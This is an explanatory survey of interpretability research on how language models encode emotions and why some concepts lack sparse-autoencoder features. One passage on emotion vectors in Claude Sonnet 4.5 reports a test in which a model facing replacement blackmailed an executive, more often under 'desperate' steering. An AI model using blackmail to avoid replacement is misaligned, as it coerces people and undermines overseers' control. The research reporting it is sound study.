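The strongest of this evidence comes from the speech models, where removing one emotion's neurons harms performance on that emotion much more than on the others. This pattern doesn't show that the neurons removed for anger, for example, are each anger neurons somewhat like CLIP's, because it would also appear if no single neuron had any special connection with anger.

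In a hypothetical layer of 10,000 neurons, every emotion has a random direction, with each neuron's weight drawn from a normal distribution. The model reads an emotion by projecting the activations onto that emotion's direction. This code is as distributed as possible, but some weights are still larger than others by chance. If a researcher picks the 0.5% of neurons with the largest positive weights for anger, those 50 neurons supply about 4.2% of the anger score but only about 0.5% of the score for any other emotion. Ablating them therefore does about eight times as much damage to anger as to sadness.

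A 4.2% loss in the score is small, but it could change the answer on many clips if the model was nearly undecided between two emotions. The effects in the speech models may well be too large for this explanation alone. The calculation shows only that we should expect selective harm whenever neurons are selected for their preference, so it can't distinguish a distributed code from a local one. Larger sets of neurons did more harm in Zhao and colleagues' tests, which suggests that many neurons contribute.

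A more decisive test would start by ablating single neurons. If one neuron represents anger, ablating it should cause most of the damage that ablating the whole group causes, and ablating the rest of the group should cause little. This should hold on new recordings and when the model describes the speaker's mood freely instead of choosing from a list. If anger is distributed, no single neuron will stand out, and the damage will grow gradually as more neurons are ablated together.

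The test also needs the control suggested earlier for CLIP, in which one randomly rotates the neuron axes, chooses 0.5% of the rotated axes by the same margin, and ablates them. If ablating the neurons does no more selective damage than ablating the rotated axes, the model has no particular tendency to store emotions in neurons. Even if it does much more, anger may still be spread over hundreds of neurons. A weak effect from ablating a single neuron would not rule out an anger neuron, since another neuron might act as a backup. One would also have to measure the candidate's precision and recall on speech that was not used to choose it.

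## Whether one dictionary feature or many carry an emotion

An emotion that involves hundreds of neurons might still have a single dictionary feature, because a feature can combine many neurons. The sadness feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 is some evidence for this, but they studied its effect on only one sentence about an unhappy character. Researchers have since searched dictionaries more systematically for emotion features. Others compute a direction for each emotion by averaging activations, without using a dictionary.

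### Counting emotion features in seven models

Shu and colleagues looked for features of six emotions in seven models: two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, four versions of Gemma 3, and Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries for every layer, with about 16,000 features per layer for the Gemma models and 32,000 for Llama. Their 9,870 texts came from four datasets in which the writers reported their own emotions. The team put each text into the prompt "In this text: [input text], the emotion implied is:" and compared the model's scores for the words "anger", "joy", "sadness", "fear", "surprise" and "disgust".

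They examined the features at the last token of the prompt, just before the model produces the emotion word. A feature counted towards an emotion if it met four conditions:

1. It fired on at least 1% of the texts.
2. Its average activation on texts with that emotion was among the top 10% of features.
3. Ablating it changed the scores for some emotion words much more than others.
4. It belonged to the smallest group of strong features whose joint ablation had nearly the full effect.

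For the third condition, the team used the entropy measure described earlier, scaled so that equal effects on all six words give 1. For example, a feature that lowers the score for "anger" by 0.5 and each of the other scores by 0.02 has an entropy of 0.40. They fitted two overlapping bell curves to the entropies of all the candidate features and kept the features that were more likely to belong to the lower-entropy curve. This method produces two groups even if the features form a continuum.

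A feature that affects two emotions can also count as selective. One that lowers "anger" and "disgust" by 0.5 each and leaves the other words unchanged has an entropy of 0.39, so it looks slightly more selective than the anger feature above. Some features counted as selective may therefore relate to both anger and disgust. These two emotions shared more features than any other pair, with an average Jaccard index of 0.12.

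On average, 251 features per model met all the conditions. Shu and colleagues also report an average of 3.3 features per layer for each emotion. Each emotion has about 49 features per model on average, which at 3.3 per layer would cover about 15 layers, but the models have between 26 and 48. The 3.3 average presumably excludes layers without any emotion features, which are mostly the early ones.

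The number of features per layer is a better guide to how many features carry an emotion than the total over all layers, because the total counts much of the same signal more than once. Features in successive layers largely pass on the same signal. To test this, the team ablated an emotion's features in one layer, then restored its features in the next layer that had any. This recovered an average of 91% of the lost score for fear and 65% for disgust.

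The count of three features per layer may still be too low. The first condition excludes any feature that fires on fewer than about 99 of the 9,870 texts, so a feature for grief over a pet would probably not qualify. Because of the choice of token, a feature that merely makes the word "disgust" more likely could also meet all four conditions, even if it had little to do with recognising disgust in the text. This is most likely in the last layers, where the features also have the largest effects. In Gemma 2 9B, ablating the earliest emotion features changed fewer than 20% of the correct answers, while ablating those in the final layers changed up to about 80%.

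### Which emotions are more concentrated

The table gives the average number of selective features for each emotion, their average effect on the score for the emotion word, and the models' F1 for that emotion before any intervention. The first two columns are averages over 11 combinations of model and dictionary, because the team tried two dictionaries for each Gemma 3 model.

| Emotion | Selective features | Effect per feature | F1 |
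|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | 33.6 | 1.04 | 0.75 |
| Surprise | 34.1 | 1.10 | 0.32 |
| Anger | 39.7 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Joy | 56.1 | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Sadness | 56.3 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Disgust | 71.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 |

Fear and surprise are the most concentrated emotions by this measure, and disgust is the least. Disgust has about twice as many features as fear, each with roughly a quarter of the effect. Disgust has the weakest features in 10 of the 11 combinations, so this result doesn't depend on one unusual model.

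An emotion might have many features because the model divides it into kinds. To check for this, the team grouped texts by the features they activated, using k-means, which sorts items into a preset number of clusters. In Gemma 2 2B, one cluster of disgust texts was about things like spoiled food and bad table manners, and the other was mostly about cruelty, insults and other offensive behaviour. In some models, joy divided into shared experiences and achievements. Sadness did not divide cleanly, and most of its clusters shared the theme of loss.

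Disgust may therefore resemble the earlier example of "athlete", where a model has several narrower concepts instead of one broad one. Sadness looks more like a single concept with many weak features. Both readings are tentative, because k-means returns clusters even when the data has no natural groups, and the team judged the clusters by reading the texts with the strongest activations.

### The same model with two dictionaries

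For each Gemma 3 model, Shu and colleagues repeated the search with a second dictionary of the same size but a different sparsity. The releases label these dictionaries "small" and "big", which probably refers to how many features are active at once. The search found 1.7 to 3.2 times as many selective features in the big dictionaries as in the small ones. The difference was largest in the instruction-tuned 12-billion-parameter model, shown in the next table.

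| Emotion | Features, small dictionary | Effect per feature | Features, big dictionary | Effect per feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 26 | 1.10 | 75 | 0.34 |
| Disgust | 34 | 0.66 | 112 | 0.29 |
| Fear | 20 | 2.07 | 103 | 0.20 |
| Joy | 34 | 0.90 | 135 | 0.22 |
| Sadness | 26 | 1.03 | 98 | 0.24 |
| Surprise | 23 | 2.00 | 74 | 0.46 |

In the same network, fear has the fewest and strongest features of the six emotions when the dictionary is small. When the dictionary is large, fear has more features than anger, sadness or surprise, and they are the weakest on average. The other three Gemma 3 models show no reversal this large, but 251 is clearly an average over particular dictionaries rather than a property of the models. The team did not test much wider dictionaries, which they note might separate finer concepts.

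### Are the difficult emotions the dispersed ones?

Shu and colleagues propose that these differences help explain why models recognise some emotions poorly. Disgust fits this explanation, since it is spread across many features and hard to recognise. Surprise doesn't fit, because it has few features with strong effects but is the hardest of the six to recognise. Sadness doesn't fit either, because it is spread across many features but easy to recognise. Across the six emotions, the rank correlation between the number of features and F1 is about −0.09, close to zero, although six emotions are too few to rule out a relationship.

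Another explanation the team offers for surprise is that the models may confuse it with joy, because features for the two emotions tend to be active on the same texts (a correlation of 0.30). But disgust and anger features are more strongly correlated (0.48), and the models still recognise disgust better than surprise.

The ablation results make it less clear that surprise is concentrated in a few features. When the team ablated all of an emotion's selected features in one layer, the answers changed most often for fear and least often for disgust, with surprise second lowest. If a few features carried surprise, removing them should have changed more of the answers. Surprise therefore looks concentrated only when measured by the effect on the score, not by the effect on the answer. The team suggests that surprise may also rely on other pathways.

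The texts may cause some of the difficulty. Earlier research found that people also have trouble identifying surprise, and that disgust often occurs together with anger. Each text here has only one label, so if a writer felt both disgust and anger, a reasonable answer could be marked wrong.

When the team multiplied the activations of disgust features in one late layer by 8, F1 for disgust rose from about 0.4 to 0.6, while F1 for most other emotions hardly changed. Disgust features may well be too weak to compete with those for anger. However, the team did not compare this with adding a fixed amount to the score for the word "disgust", which might help just as much without showing anything about how the model represents disgust. Amplifying surprise features in the same way made recognition of nearly all emotions worse.

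### Emotion spaces with thousands of features

A much looser criterion for counting features gives much larger numbers. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, started with 26 emotion words and the words people associated with each in a large survey. For each emotion, they kept up to ten words whose feature activations were most similar to those of the emotion word, and included every feature that fired on any of them. In layer 9 of Gemma 2 9B, with a dictionary of 16,384 features, this gave an average of 1,277 features per emotion.

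Most of these features can't be specific to one emotion. The 26 emotions together used 8,249 features, half of the dictionary. At 1,277 features per emotion, the total with overlaps is about 33,200, so each feature belonged to four emotions on average. The number of features per emotion also depends heavily on the layer, and was only 246 in layer 31.

Wu and colleagues built one such space for English and another for Chinese, then tested them against human ratings of valence and arousal for 13,915 English and 11,310 Chinese words. Features in both spaces predicted the ratings about as well as the entire dictionary did, and better than features in neither space. Valence was easier to predict than arousal, and predictions were less accurate across languages than within a language.

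This is reasonable evidence that the features contain information about emotion, but weaker evidence that the team picked out the emotional ones. Features outside both spaces had not fired on any of the selected words, so they might rarely fire on single words of any kind. Ruling this out would require comparing features that fire about equally often.

The team also compressed the feature activations to three dimensions, each of which correlated with valence and arousal. But they used the emotion labels to train the compression, which pulls words with the same label together, so the correlation reflects the arrangement of 26 groups more than it reflects thousands of independent words.

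For steering, Wu and colleagues needed far fewer features, about 40 per emotion in Gemma and about 4 in Llama 3 8B. They tuned the number of features separately for each emotion and model, and the two dictionaries differed in size, so the tenfold difference doesn't mean that Llama concentrates emotions in fewer features. Stronger steering made a separate classifier more likely to recognise the intended emotion in the models' sentences.

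### Steering valence instead of sadness

A model might have no feature for sadness and still represent it through features for low valence and low arousal, much as CLIP represents "jealous" by combining other neurons. In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen3-8B for features for valence, arousal and dominance (the sense of being in control). They gave the model the same tasks with different emotion labels, took the 50 features that changed most for each dimension, and kept those that changed consistently.

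Steering with these features affected the model's performance on tasks unrelated to emotion. On a test of logical reasoning, the gap between the best and worst success rates across valence settings was 34.1% of the average rate. This figure fell to 3.4% with randomly chosen features, and to 6.6% when random features replaced half of the originals.

If all the features contributed equally and independently, replacing half of them should have left about half of the variation, or 17%. The much larger drop suggests either that the features work together or that the replaced half included a few important ones. Repeating the test with different halves would help to distinguish these explanations, because the results should vary widely between halves if a few features matter most.

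### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) applied the averaging approach to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", they had the model write 1,200 short stories about a character feeling that emotion, 12 on each of 100 topics. This produced about 205,000 stories in total.

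They averaged the residual stream over each story from the 50th token onwards, since the emotion should be apparent by then. If $\bar{\mathbf{x}}_e$ is the average over all stories for emotion *e*, its emotion vector is

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \bar{\mathbf{x}}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'} \bar{\mathbf{x}}_{e'}$$

The subtraction removes whatever all the stories have in common, such as their narrative form. But the vectors still sometimes responded to things unrelated to emotion. To reduce this, the team recorded activations on emotionally neutral conversations and found the main directions along which those activations vary (their principal components). From each emotion vector, they removed enough of these directions to account for half of the variance in the neutral activations. Their main findings also held without this step.

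The team then measured the vectors' activations on a large collection of documents unrelated to the stories. The passages with the strongest activations illustrated the right emotions, though this gives little indication of how many such passages the vectors missed. Most of the vectors also made related words more likely, such as "grief", "tears" and "lonely" for the "sad" vector.

A more demanding test varied a number in an otherwise nearly identical message. In one example, a user said they felt great after taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for help getting more. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 mg than when it was 1,000 mg. Both versions sound equally cheerful, so the vector must reflect what the dose implies rather than the emotional tone of the words.

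To test whether the vectors influence the model, the team repeatedly asked it which of two activities it would prefer, using a set of 64 that ranged from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. They converted the choices into Elo scores, a chess rating system in which a larger gap makes the higher-rated player more likely to win. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to have higher scores (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to have lower ones (−0.74).

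They then steered the model while it read half of the activities, but not the other half. Steering with the "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by an average of 212, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. If two activities are otherwise equally popular, a gain of 212 means the model would choose the steered one about 77% of the time, and a loss of 303 means it would choose it about 15% of the time. Across 35 emotion vectors, the effects of steering correlated at 0.85 with the effects predicted from the unsteered activations.

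This experiment may mainly show that valence affects preferences. A blackmail test separates the emotions better. An earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and discovered that the executive responsible was having an affair. In one version of the scenario, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs. Mild steering with "desperate" raised this to 72%, and equally mild steering with "calm" reduced it to zero. Steering with "happy" and with "sad" both lowered the rate, so whether an emotion was pleasant did not determine the outcome. Sofroniew and colleagues say none of this implies that the model feels anything.

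### The geometry of the vectors

Vectors for similar emotions point in similar directions. Joy is close to excitement, fear to anxiety and sadness to grief, while joy and sadness have a negative cosine similarity. When Sofroniew and colleagues divided the 171 vectors into ten clusters, the groups made intuitive sense. One contained sadness, grief and melancholy, and another contained anger, hostility and frustration. The arrangement was fairly stable from the early-middle layers to the late ones.

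The vectors differed most along a direction running from fear and panic to joy and optimism, which accounted for 26% of their variance. The second direction accounted for 15% and roughly separated calm, reflective states from angry or playful ones. Across the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier study, the first direction correlated with valence at 0.81 and the second with arousal at 0.66. Wu and colleagues had reported the same two dimensions in other models.

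Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising and expected a simple model of word meanings to give a similar picture. The two main directions leave 59% of the variance unexplained, so the vectors contain more than pleasantness and intensity. If emotions form a continuous surface, a dictionary could divide it into many small pieces, as in the earlier example of the days of the week.

### More than one direction for the same emotion

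Sofroniew and colleagues found more than one vector for each emotion. They generated conversations in which the two speakers felt different emotions, and averaged the model's activations separately over each speaker's turns. This gave one vector for the current speaker's emotion and another for the other speaker's. For the same emotion, the two vectors were almost perpendicular. The vectors from the stories were closer to those for the current speaker.

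The vectors did not depend on which speaker was the user and which was the AI assistant, and they were much the same when the team replaced both with generic characters. The model therefore appears to have at least two directions for anger, one for "the speaker is angry" and one for "the other person is angry". Computing only the first would miss much of what the model represents about the other person's anger.

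The team also looked for a direction that always tracks a character's emotion, even when the emotion isn't relevant to what the character is saying. They trained a classifier on conversations in which characters expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions. On new examples with hidden emotions, it was right 76% of the time, compared with 6.7% for random guessing among 15 emotions. But in ordinary documents, the passages that most activated its directions had little to do with emotion. The team suspected that the classifier had learned quirks of the training conversations.

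### Why averaging cannot count units

The averaging method returns one vector for each emotion word on the researchers' list, so their 171 words gave 171 vectors, and 300 words would have given 300. The number of vectors therefore depends on English vocabulary and the researchers' choices, not on how many units the model has.

Averaging over sad stories can produce what looks like a single sadness direction even when the model has separate features for different kinds of sadness. Suppose a model has one feature for bereavement, with direction (1, 0), and another for loneliness, with direction (0, 1). If half of the sad stories are about each, and we ignore the subtraction of the overall average, the average is (0.5, 0.5), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. Both kinds of story score 0.71 on this vector, so it looks like a good sadness detector. Steering with it makes a text more mournful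 and lonelier, which readers would reasonably describe as sadder.

Suppose a second model has a single sadness feature that points in the direction (0.71, 0.71). Averaging gives the same vector as in the first model. The models differ only in their activations for individual stories, which lie on two separate axes in the first model and along one diagonal in the second. A dictionary could in principle tell the models apart, because its directions are chosen to explain individual activations.

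However, an SAE trained on the second model might produce separate features for bereavement and loneliness if other information in the activations distinguished them. Emotion vectors are easier to reproduce because averaging doesn't depend on a dictionary's size or sparsity, but they do depend on the choice of stories and tokens.

### Comparing emotion vectors with features

Shu and colleagues compared the two kinds of intervention, but only as ways of improving recognition. They calculated a vector for each emotion by subtracting the average activation on all the other emotions from the average on that emotion. With equal numbers of texts per emotion, this gives the same direction as subtracting the average over all emotions, so the method is close to that of Sofroniew and colleagues, who also removed neutral components.

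For each model, they learned one multiplier for each emotion vector in the best layer. They also learned one multiplier for each selected dictionary feature, with an average of 251 features per model across many layers. The table gives F1 averaged over the six emotions and the seven models. EmoEvent is a dataset they did not use for training.

| Intervention | Main dataset | EmoEvent |
|---|---|---|
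| None | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Emotion vectors | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| Dictionary features | 0.70 | 0.46 |

The dictionary features did better on the main dataset, but the vectors did slightly better on EmoEvent. The vectors reduced some models' general ability to predict text more than the features did. For the pretrained Gemma 3 12B, perplexity (a measure of prediction error) rose from 11.2 to 16.5 with the vectors and stayed at 11.2 with the features.

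The features' advantage on the main dataset is weak evidence that several units carry each emotion. The features had about 40 times as many adjustable numbers, so they could also fit the training texts more closely, which might explain why their lead disappeared on EmoEvent. A fairer comparison would restrict both methods to one layer and give them the same number of multipliers. That comparison still would not show how an emotion vector relates to individual features, because the team did not break the vectors down into features.

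### What would settle the question

One could start by computing a model's sadness vector and training a dictionary on the same layer. If one feature carries sadness, its direction should have a cosine similarity near 1 with the vector. If the vector is an equal mixture of *n* perpendicular features, its similarity to each is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.71 for two features, 0.5 for four and 0.16 for forty. Repeating the comparison with dictionaries of different sizes, sparsities and random seeds would show whether the number of features changes with the dictionary, as it does for fear in Gemma 3.

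The next step would be to measure which features fire on individual sad texts, selected to cover different subjects and to include some where the sadness is weak or unstated. Features that fire together on most of these texts could be parts of one signal. If one group of features fires on texts about bereavement and another on texts about loneliness, the model probably has narrower concepts that English groups under one word.

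The ablation test proposed earlier for anger neurons could then show whether the model uses the features. It would compare the effect of removing the best single feature with the effect of removing the whole set and with that of removing the sadness vector.

A final check would be to remove the sadness vector's direction from the activations and train a new dictionary on what is left, as in the earlier experiment on features that fire very often. If the new dictionary has no sadness features, the old ones were probably pieces of one direction. In the invented model with separate features for bereavement and loneliness, part of each feature would remain. The sadness direction there is the diagonal, and removing it turns (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5) and (0, 1) into (−0.5, 0.5), so a new dictionary could still separate the two kinds of sadness.

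## Why some known concepts have no dictionary feature

Some concepts that a model clearly knows seem to have no dictionary feature. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them, but in their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the 32 boroughs.

The search may have missed some features. The boroughs may also be too rare in text for a dictionary of that size, or training may have used the available features for something else. Whether a larger dictionary would help depends on which explanation is right.

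### How the search worked

Templeton and colleagues gave the model a short phrase that named the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and took the five features that were most active on the final token. Claude 3 Sonnet wrote an explanation of what each one responds to, and a human rater decided whether any of the explanations singled out the concept. "Mid-20th century physicists, especially Richard Feynman" would just barely have counted, but "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not have.

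This procedure can miss a feature that exists. Up to 300 features are active on an average token, and a borough feature that ranked sixth would not have reached the rater. A feature might also fire on descriptions of Hackney but not on the bare name, or on an earlier token of the name instead of the last. Its explanation might be too broad, as automatic labels often are. The search also covered only the model's middle layer.

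The method can also overcount. The rater accepted explanations that covered only a subset of the concept, and nobody checked how often the features fired on other mentions of it, so some of the features counted in the 60% may have low recall.

### How common a concept has to be

The team ran a similar search on chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables to find out which concepts get a feature. Each group had 100 to 200 concepts. They chose concepts with an unambiguous one-word name and estimated how often each name occurs in text like the SAE's training data. These estimates were rough because, for example, they included uses of "lead" as a verb.

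Elements mentioned often in the text almost always had a feature, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having a feature when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live features. Rescaling the frequencies by the number of live features made the three dictionaries' curves roughly coincide.

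The table shows what this rule implies. The real thresholds were slightly lower than these, and the last row is an extrapolation.

| Live features | One over the number of live features | Mentions per billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
| 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million | 370 |
| 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 83 |
| 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live features. If 65% of the features were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the total would be nearly three billion. Training would also need more data. If an SAE needs 1,000 occurrences of a concept to learn a feature for it, training would take 12 billion tokens for a concept that occurs once in 12 million, and a trillion for one that occurs once in a billion. However, the rule may not hold that far, because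 the three dictionaries span only a twelvefold range in live features, and a billion is more than 80 times the largest count.

Templeton and colleagues speculate about a link with Zipf's law, under which the *n*th most common item is about 1/*n* as frequent as the most common one. If concepts follow this law and a dictionary covers the most common ones first, doubling its live features would halve the frequency of the rarest concept it covers, which fits the results. Zipf's law alone doesn't explain why the threshold is so close to one over the number of live features and not, say, a tenth of that. This would depend on how often the most common concepts occur.

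It is also unclear whether a rare element lacks a feature because it rarely appeared in the SAE's training text, or because it rarely appeared in Sonnet's and Sonnet therefore represents it less distinctly. The two texts were very similar, so an element that was rare in one was probably rare in the other. Training a new SAE on text that mentions the rare elements much more often, while leaving Sonnet unchanged, could separate the two explanations. If features for those elements appeared, the original SAE's training data was the problem.

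### Dead features

About 22 million of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead, so they could not represent any concept. If all 34 million had stayed alive, the rule above would predict a threshold of about 30 mentions per billion tokens instead of 83. The team expected better training to reduce the number of dead features. Some SAEs now have a term in their training objective that encourages every feature to fire.

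A feature counted as dead if it didn't fire in a sample of ten million tokens, so the number of dead features depends on the sample size. A working feature that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has about a 43% chance of not firing in that sample. Some of the features counted as dead may therefore represent rare concepts. A feature that fires once in a billion tokens would have a 99% chance of appearing dead, so telling features that rare from broken ones would take a much larger sample.

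### Feature absorption

A concept can also seem missing in some contexts because its feature doesn't fire when a more specific one does. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They studied it using the first letters of words, which are easy to check. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, followed by a new word, and compared dictionary features with linear probes trained on the model's activations for the new word.

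In a dictionary of about 16,000 features, one feature detected words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It did not fire on "short", although a probe for the same property classified the word correctly and the model could spell it. A feature for variants of "short" fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the first feature's, but its activation was about five times as strong. It therefore contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the first feature does on other words.

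Ablating the "short" feature greatly weakened the model's preference for S over other letters. Removing the probe's direction from the feature before ablating it eliminated this effect. This is good evidence that the "short" feature had taken over the information about spelling.

The sparsity penalty explains why some known concepts have no dictionary feature. Let **s** and **w** be perpendicular unit vectors for "starts with S" and the word "short". Since "short" starts with S, its activations are **s** + **w**. The table compares two dictionaries, each with one feature for the letter and one for the word.

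| Decoder directions | Activations on another S-word | Activations on "short" | Penalty on "short" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **s** and **w** | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| **s** and **s** + **w** | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the letter feature's encoder uses the direction **s** − **w**, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The penalty, which depends on each direction's length, is 1.41 because **s** + **w** has length √2. Both dictionaries reconstruct every word perfectly, so training favours the second, which has the lower penalty. Chanin and colleagues prove that more absorption also always lowers the loss when the penalty ignores the directions' lengths, as long as the specific concept sometimes occurs.

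Absorption also occurs in SAEs trained on artificial data made from four known directions, each representing a concept. When the four concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one occurred only together with a second, more general concept, the SAE absorbed the general concept into the specific one's feature and still recovered the other two. Absorption can be partial when the general concept varies in strength. On inputs with both concepts, the general concept's feature fired at about 0.22 instead of 1 when that concept had its typical strength, and not at all when it was weaker.

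To measure absorption in language models, the team looked for words that the probe classified correctly but all the main features for the letter missed. They counted a case as absorption if one other feature, at least slightly aligned with the probe, had a much larger ablation effect than any other. The absorption rate is the share of the probe's correctly classified words that meet these conditions. They found absorption in every dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and the rate rose with the size and sparsity of the dictionary. The measure undercounts absorption because it ignores partial absorption and cases with several absorbing features. *SAEBench* extended it to include both.

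Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on Gemma 2 2B, with about 40 active per token. A BatchTopK dictionary, which limits the average number of active features, had an absorption rate of 0.49. A Matryoshka dictionary had a rate of 0.05, because its first group of features has to reconstruct the model's activations without the more specific ones. The Matryoshka dictionary needed one feature per letter, compared with three for BatchTopK, but explained slightly less of the variance (70% compared with 72%).

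Absorption also affects concepts more meaningful than first letters. In a small model trained on children's stories, Bussmann and colleagues found a feature for female words in a 300-feature dictionary, which fired on "she", "girl" and names such as "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 features, the matching feature no longer fired on "Lily", which now had a feature of its own. A sadness feature might not fire on texts about bereavement for the same reason. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts, which should show how often this happens.

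Absorption is unlikely to explain why a borough has no feature, because it makes general features unreliable by giving more specific concepts their own features. It could stop a "London borough" feature from activating on Hackney, but only if the dictionary had a Hackney feature.

### Feature hedging

When a dictionary has too few features, a concept without its own feature can get mixed into the features of related concepts. *Feature Hedging*, which named this problem, attributes it to the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty.

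Suppose a dictionary has one feature for two perpendicular concepts, "London" and "Hackney". London occurs alone in 30% of inputs and with Hackney in 10%, always with strength 1, and Hackney never occurs without London. If the feature points exactly along London, it reconstructs London perfectly but misses Hackney, so the average squared error is 0.1. If the feature tilts about 17 degrees towards Hackney, it reconstructs the London-only inputs slightly less accurately, but the average error falls to 0.07. Training therefore produces a London feature that contains some Hackney.

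In experiments with one feature and two concepts, the feature mixed the two whenever one concept occurred only with the other, even with a stronger sparsity penalty. When the concepts tended not to occur together, the feature included a negative amount of the second. When they were independent, the feature represented only one of them, although the decoder's offset included some of the other.

To measure hedging in real dictionaries, the team trained an SAE on 250 million tokens and added 64 new features. They then trained both the original and enlarged versions on another 250 million tokens. If the old features had contained parts of the concepts that the new ones represent, the old decoder directions should lose those parts. The team measured how far the old directions changed along the new ones and subtracted the change expected along 64 random directions.

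In tests, hedging was greatest in dictionaries with 4,096 features or fewer. It decreased as dictionaries grew but was still present at 65,536 features, the largest size tested. Matryoshka dictionaries reduce absorption but are especially prone to hedging, because their first groups of features are effectively small dictionaries.

Hedging could explain how a model's knowledge of a borough leaves traces in a dictionary that has no feature for that borough. It also means that a concept with no feature can make other features less accurate. For example, some San Francisco features might respond weakly to a nearby town that has no feature.

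### Whether larger dictionaries fill the gaps

A larger dictionary should reduce hedging and cover rarer concepts, but it can also increase absorption and would take more computing power to train. Templeton and colleagues thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, and that finding them all in every layer would take much more computing power than training Claude 3 Sonnet did.

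Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, asked what an SAE would do with the extra features. If concept *i* occurs with probability $p_i$ and receives $n_i$ features, the expected loss is

$$\sum_i p_i\, L_i(n_i)$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on that concept when it is present. They assume that each feature serves only one concept and that concepts do not overlap, which excludes absorption.

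One feature is enough to represent a concept that is either present or absent. If all concepts were like this, an SAE would do best by giving one feature to each of the most common concepts, and a larger dictionary would add rarer concepts in order of frequency. But extra features can keep improving how a continuous concept is represented, as in the earlier example of the weekdays. An SAE might therefore do better by dividing a common continuous concept more finely than by learning a rare concept such as a borough.

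The outcome depends on two rates. Suppose the frequency of the *i*th most common concept falls as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$. If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts found grows in proportion to the size of the dictionary, *N*. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as

$$N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$$

With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger represents only about five times as many concepts. In one simulation, only the most common concept was continuous and β was much smaller than α. A dictionary of 100 million features represented just 3 million concepts, because the other 97 million features were all used for the continuous concept.

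Michaud and colleagues don't know whether real dictionaries behave this way. They trained SAEs on artificial data to estimate β. On hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05, and the loss kept falling even with 10,000 features. But when the points' distance from the centre also varied, the loss levelled off after about two features per dimension. The second case is probably more realistic, because concepts vary in strength as well as kind. They regard this as perhaps the best argument against the pessimistic scenario.

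Their estimate of α is less reliable. They measured how fast firing rates fall from the most common features to the rarest in two public dictionaries for Gemma, found slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, and took these to imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But by their own definition, the slope should equal −(1 + α), which would make α negative and favour the optimistic scenario. Absorption and continuous concepts could also distort the firing rates, so the slopes are weak evidence either way.

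The frequency threshold in Claude 3 Sonnet is consistent with both the optimistic and the pessimistic scenarios. Under this model, the frequency of the rarest concept found falls as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ in the optimistic scenario and as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ in the pessimistic one. The measured threshold fell roughly as 1/*N*, which fits the optimistic scenario if α is near zero and the pessimistic one if β is near zero.

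The similarity between features is another clue, because a dictionary that covers one shape with many features should have many nearly identical directions. Michaud and colleagues found few such directions in Gemma's dictionaries. Some dictionaries had 10 to 100 features with a similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour, but in the one dictionary they examined more closely, those neighbours were all dead features. A dictionary for the image classifier Inception v1 had many more close pairs, which might cover different parts of a continuous concept or just be duplicates.

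*The Geometric Wall* (2026) suggests that some reconstruction error will remain however large a dictionary becomes. It fitted scaling laws to 844 public dictionaries covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models. The benefit of adding features varied between layers with the dimension and curvature of the activations. Six layers had enough dictionary sizes to estimate a lower limit on the error, and these limits followed the same pattern. This fits the idea that a sparse sum of directions cannot fully reproduce a curved shape. The results don't show which concepts are missing, because a dictionary could have a feature for every known concept and still leave some error.

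A dictionary might also represent a general concept and leave out the specific ones, the reverse of what happens with "short". Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, model families such as fruit, in which every member shares one direction and adds a part of its own with length *s*. If an input contains *k* members, one feature per member costs λ*k* in penalties and leaves no error. A single fruit feature costs only λ but leaves an error of *s*²*k*. The single feature is cheaper if

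$$\lambda > \frac{s^2 k}{k-1}$$

For *s* = 0.5, this limit is 0.5 with two fruits present and 0.33 with four. With one fruit present, the single feature never gives a lower loss, because both options use one feature and only the fruit-specific feature leaves no error. This mechanism is therefore more likely to affect concepts that occur together in lists than a borough mentioned alone.

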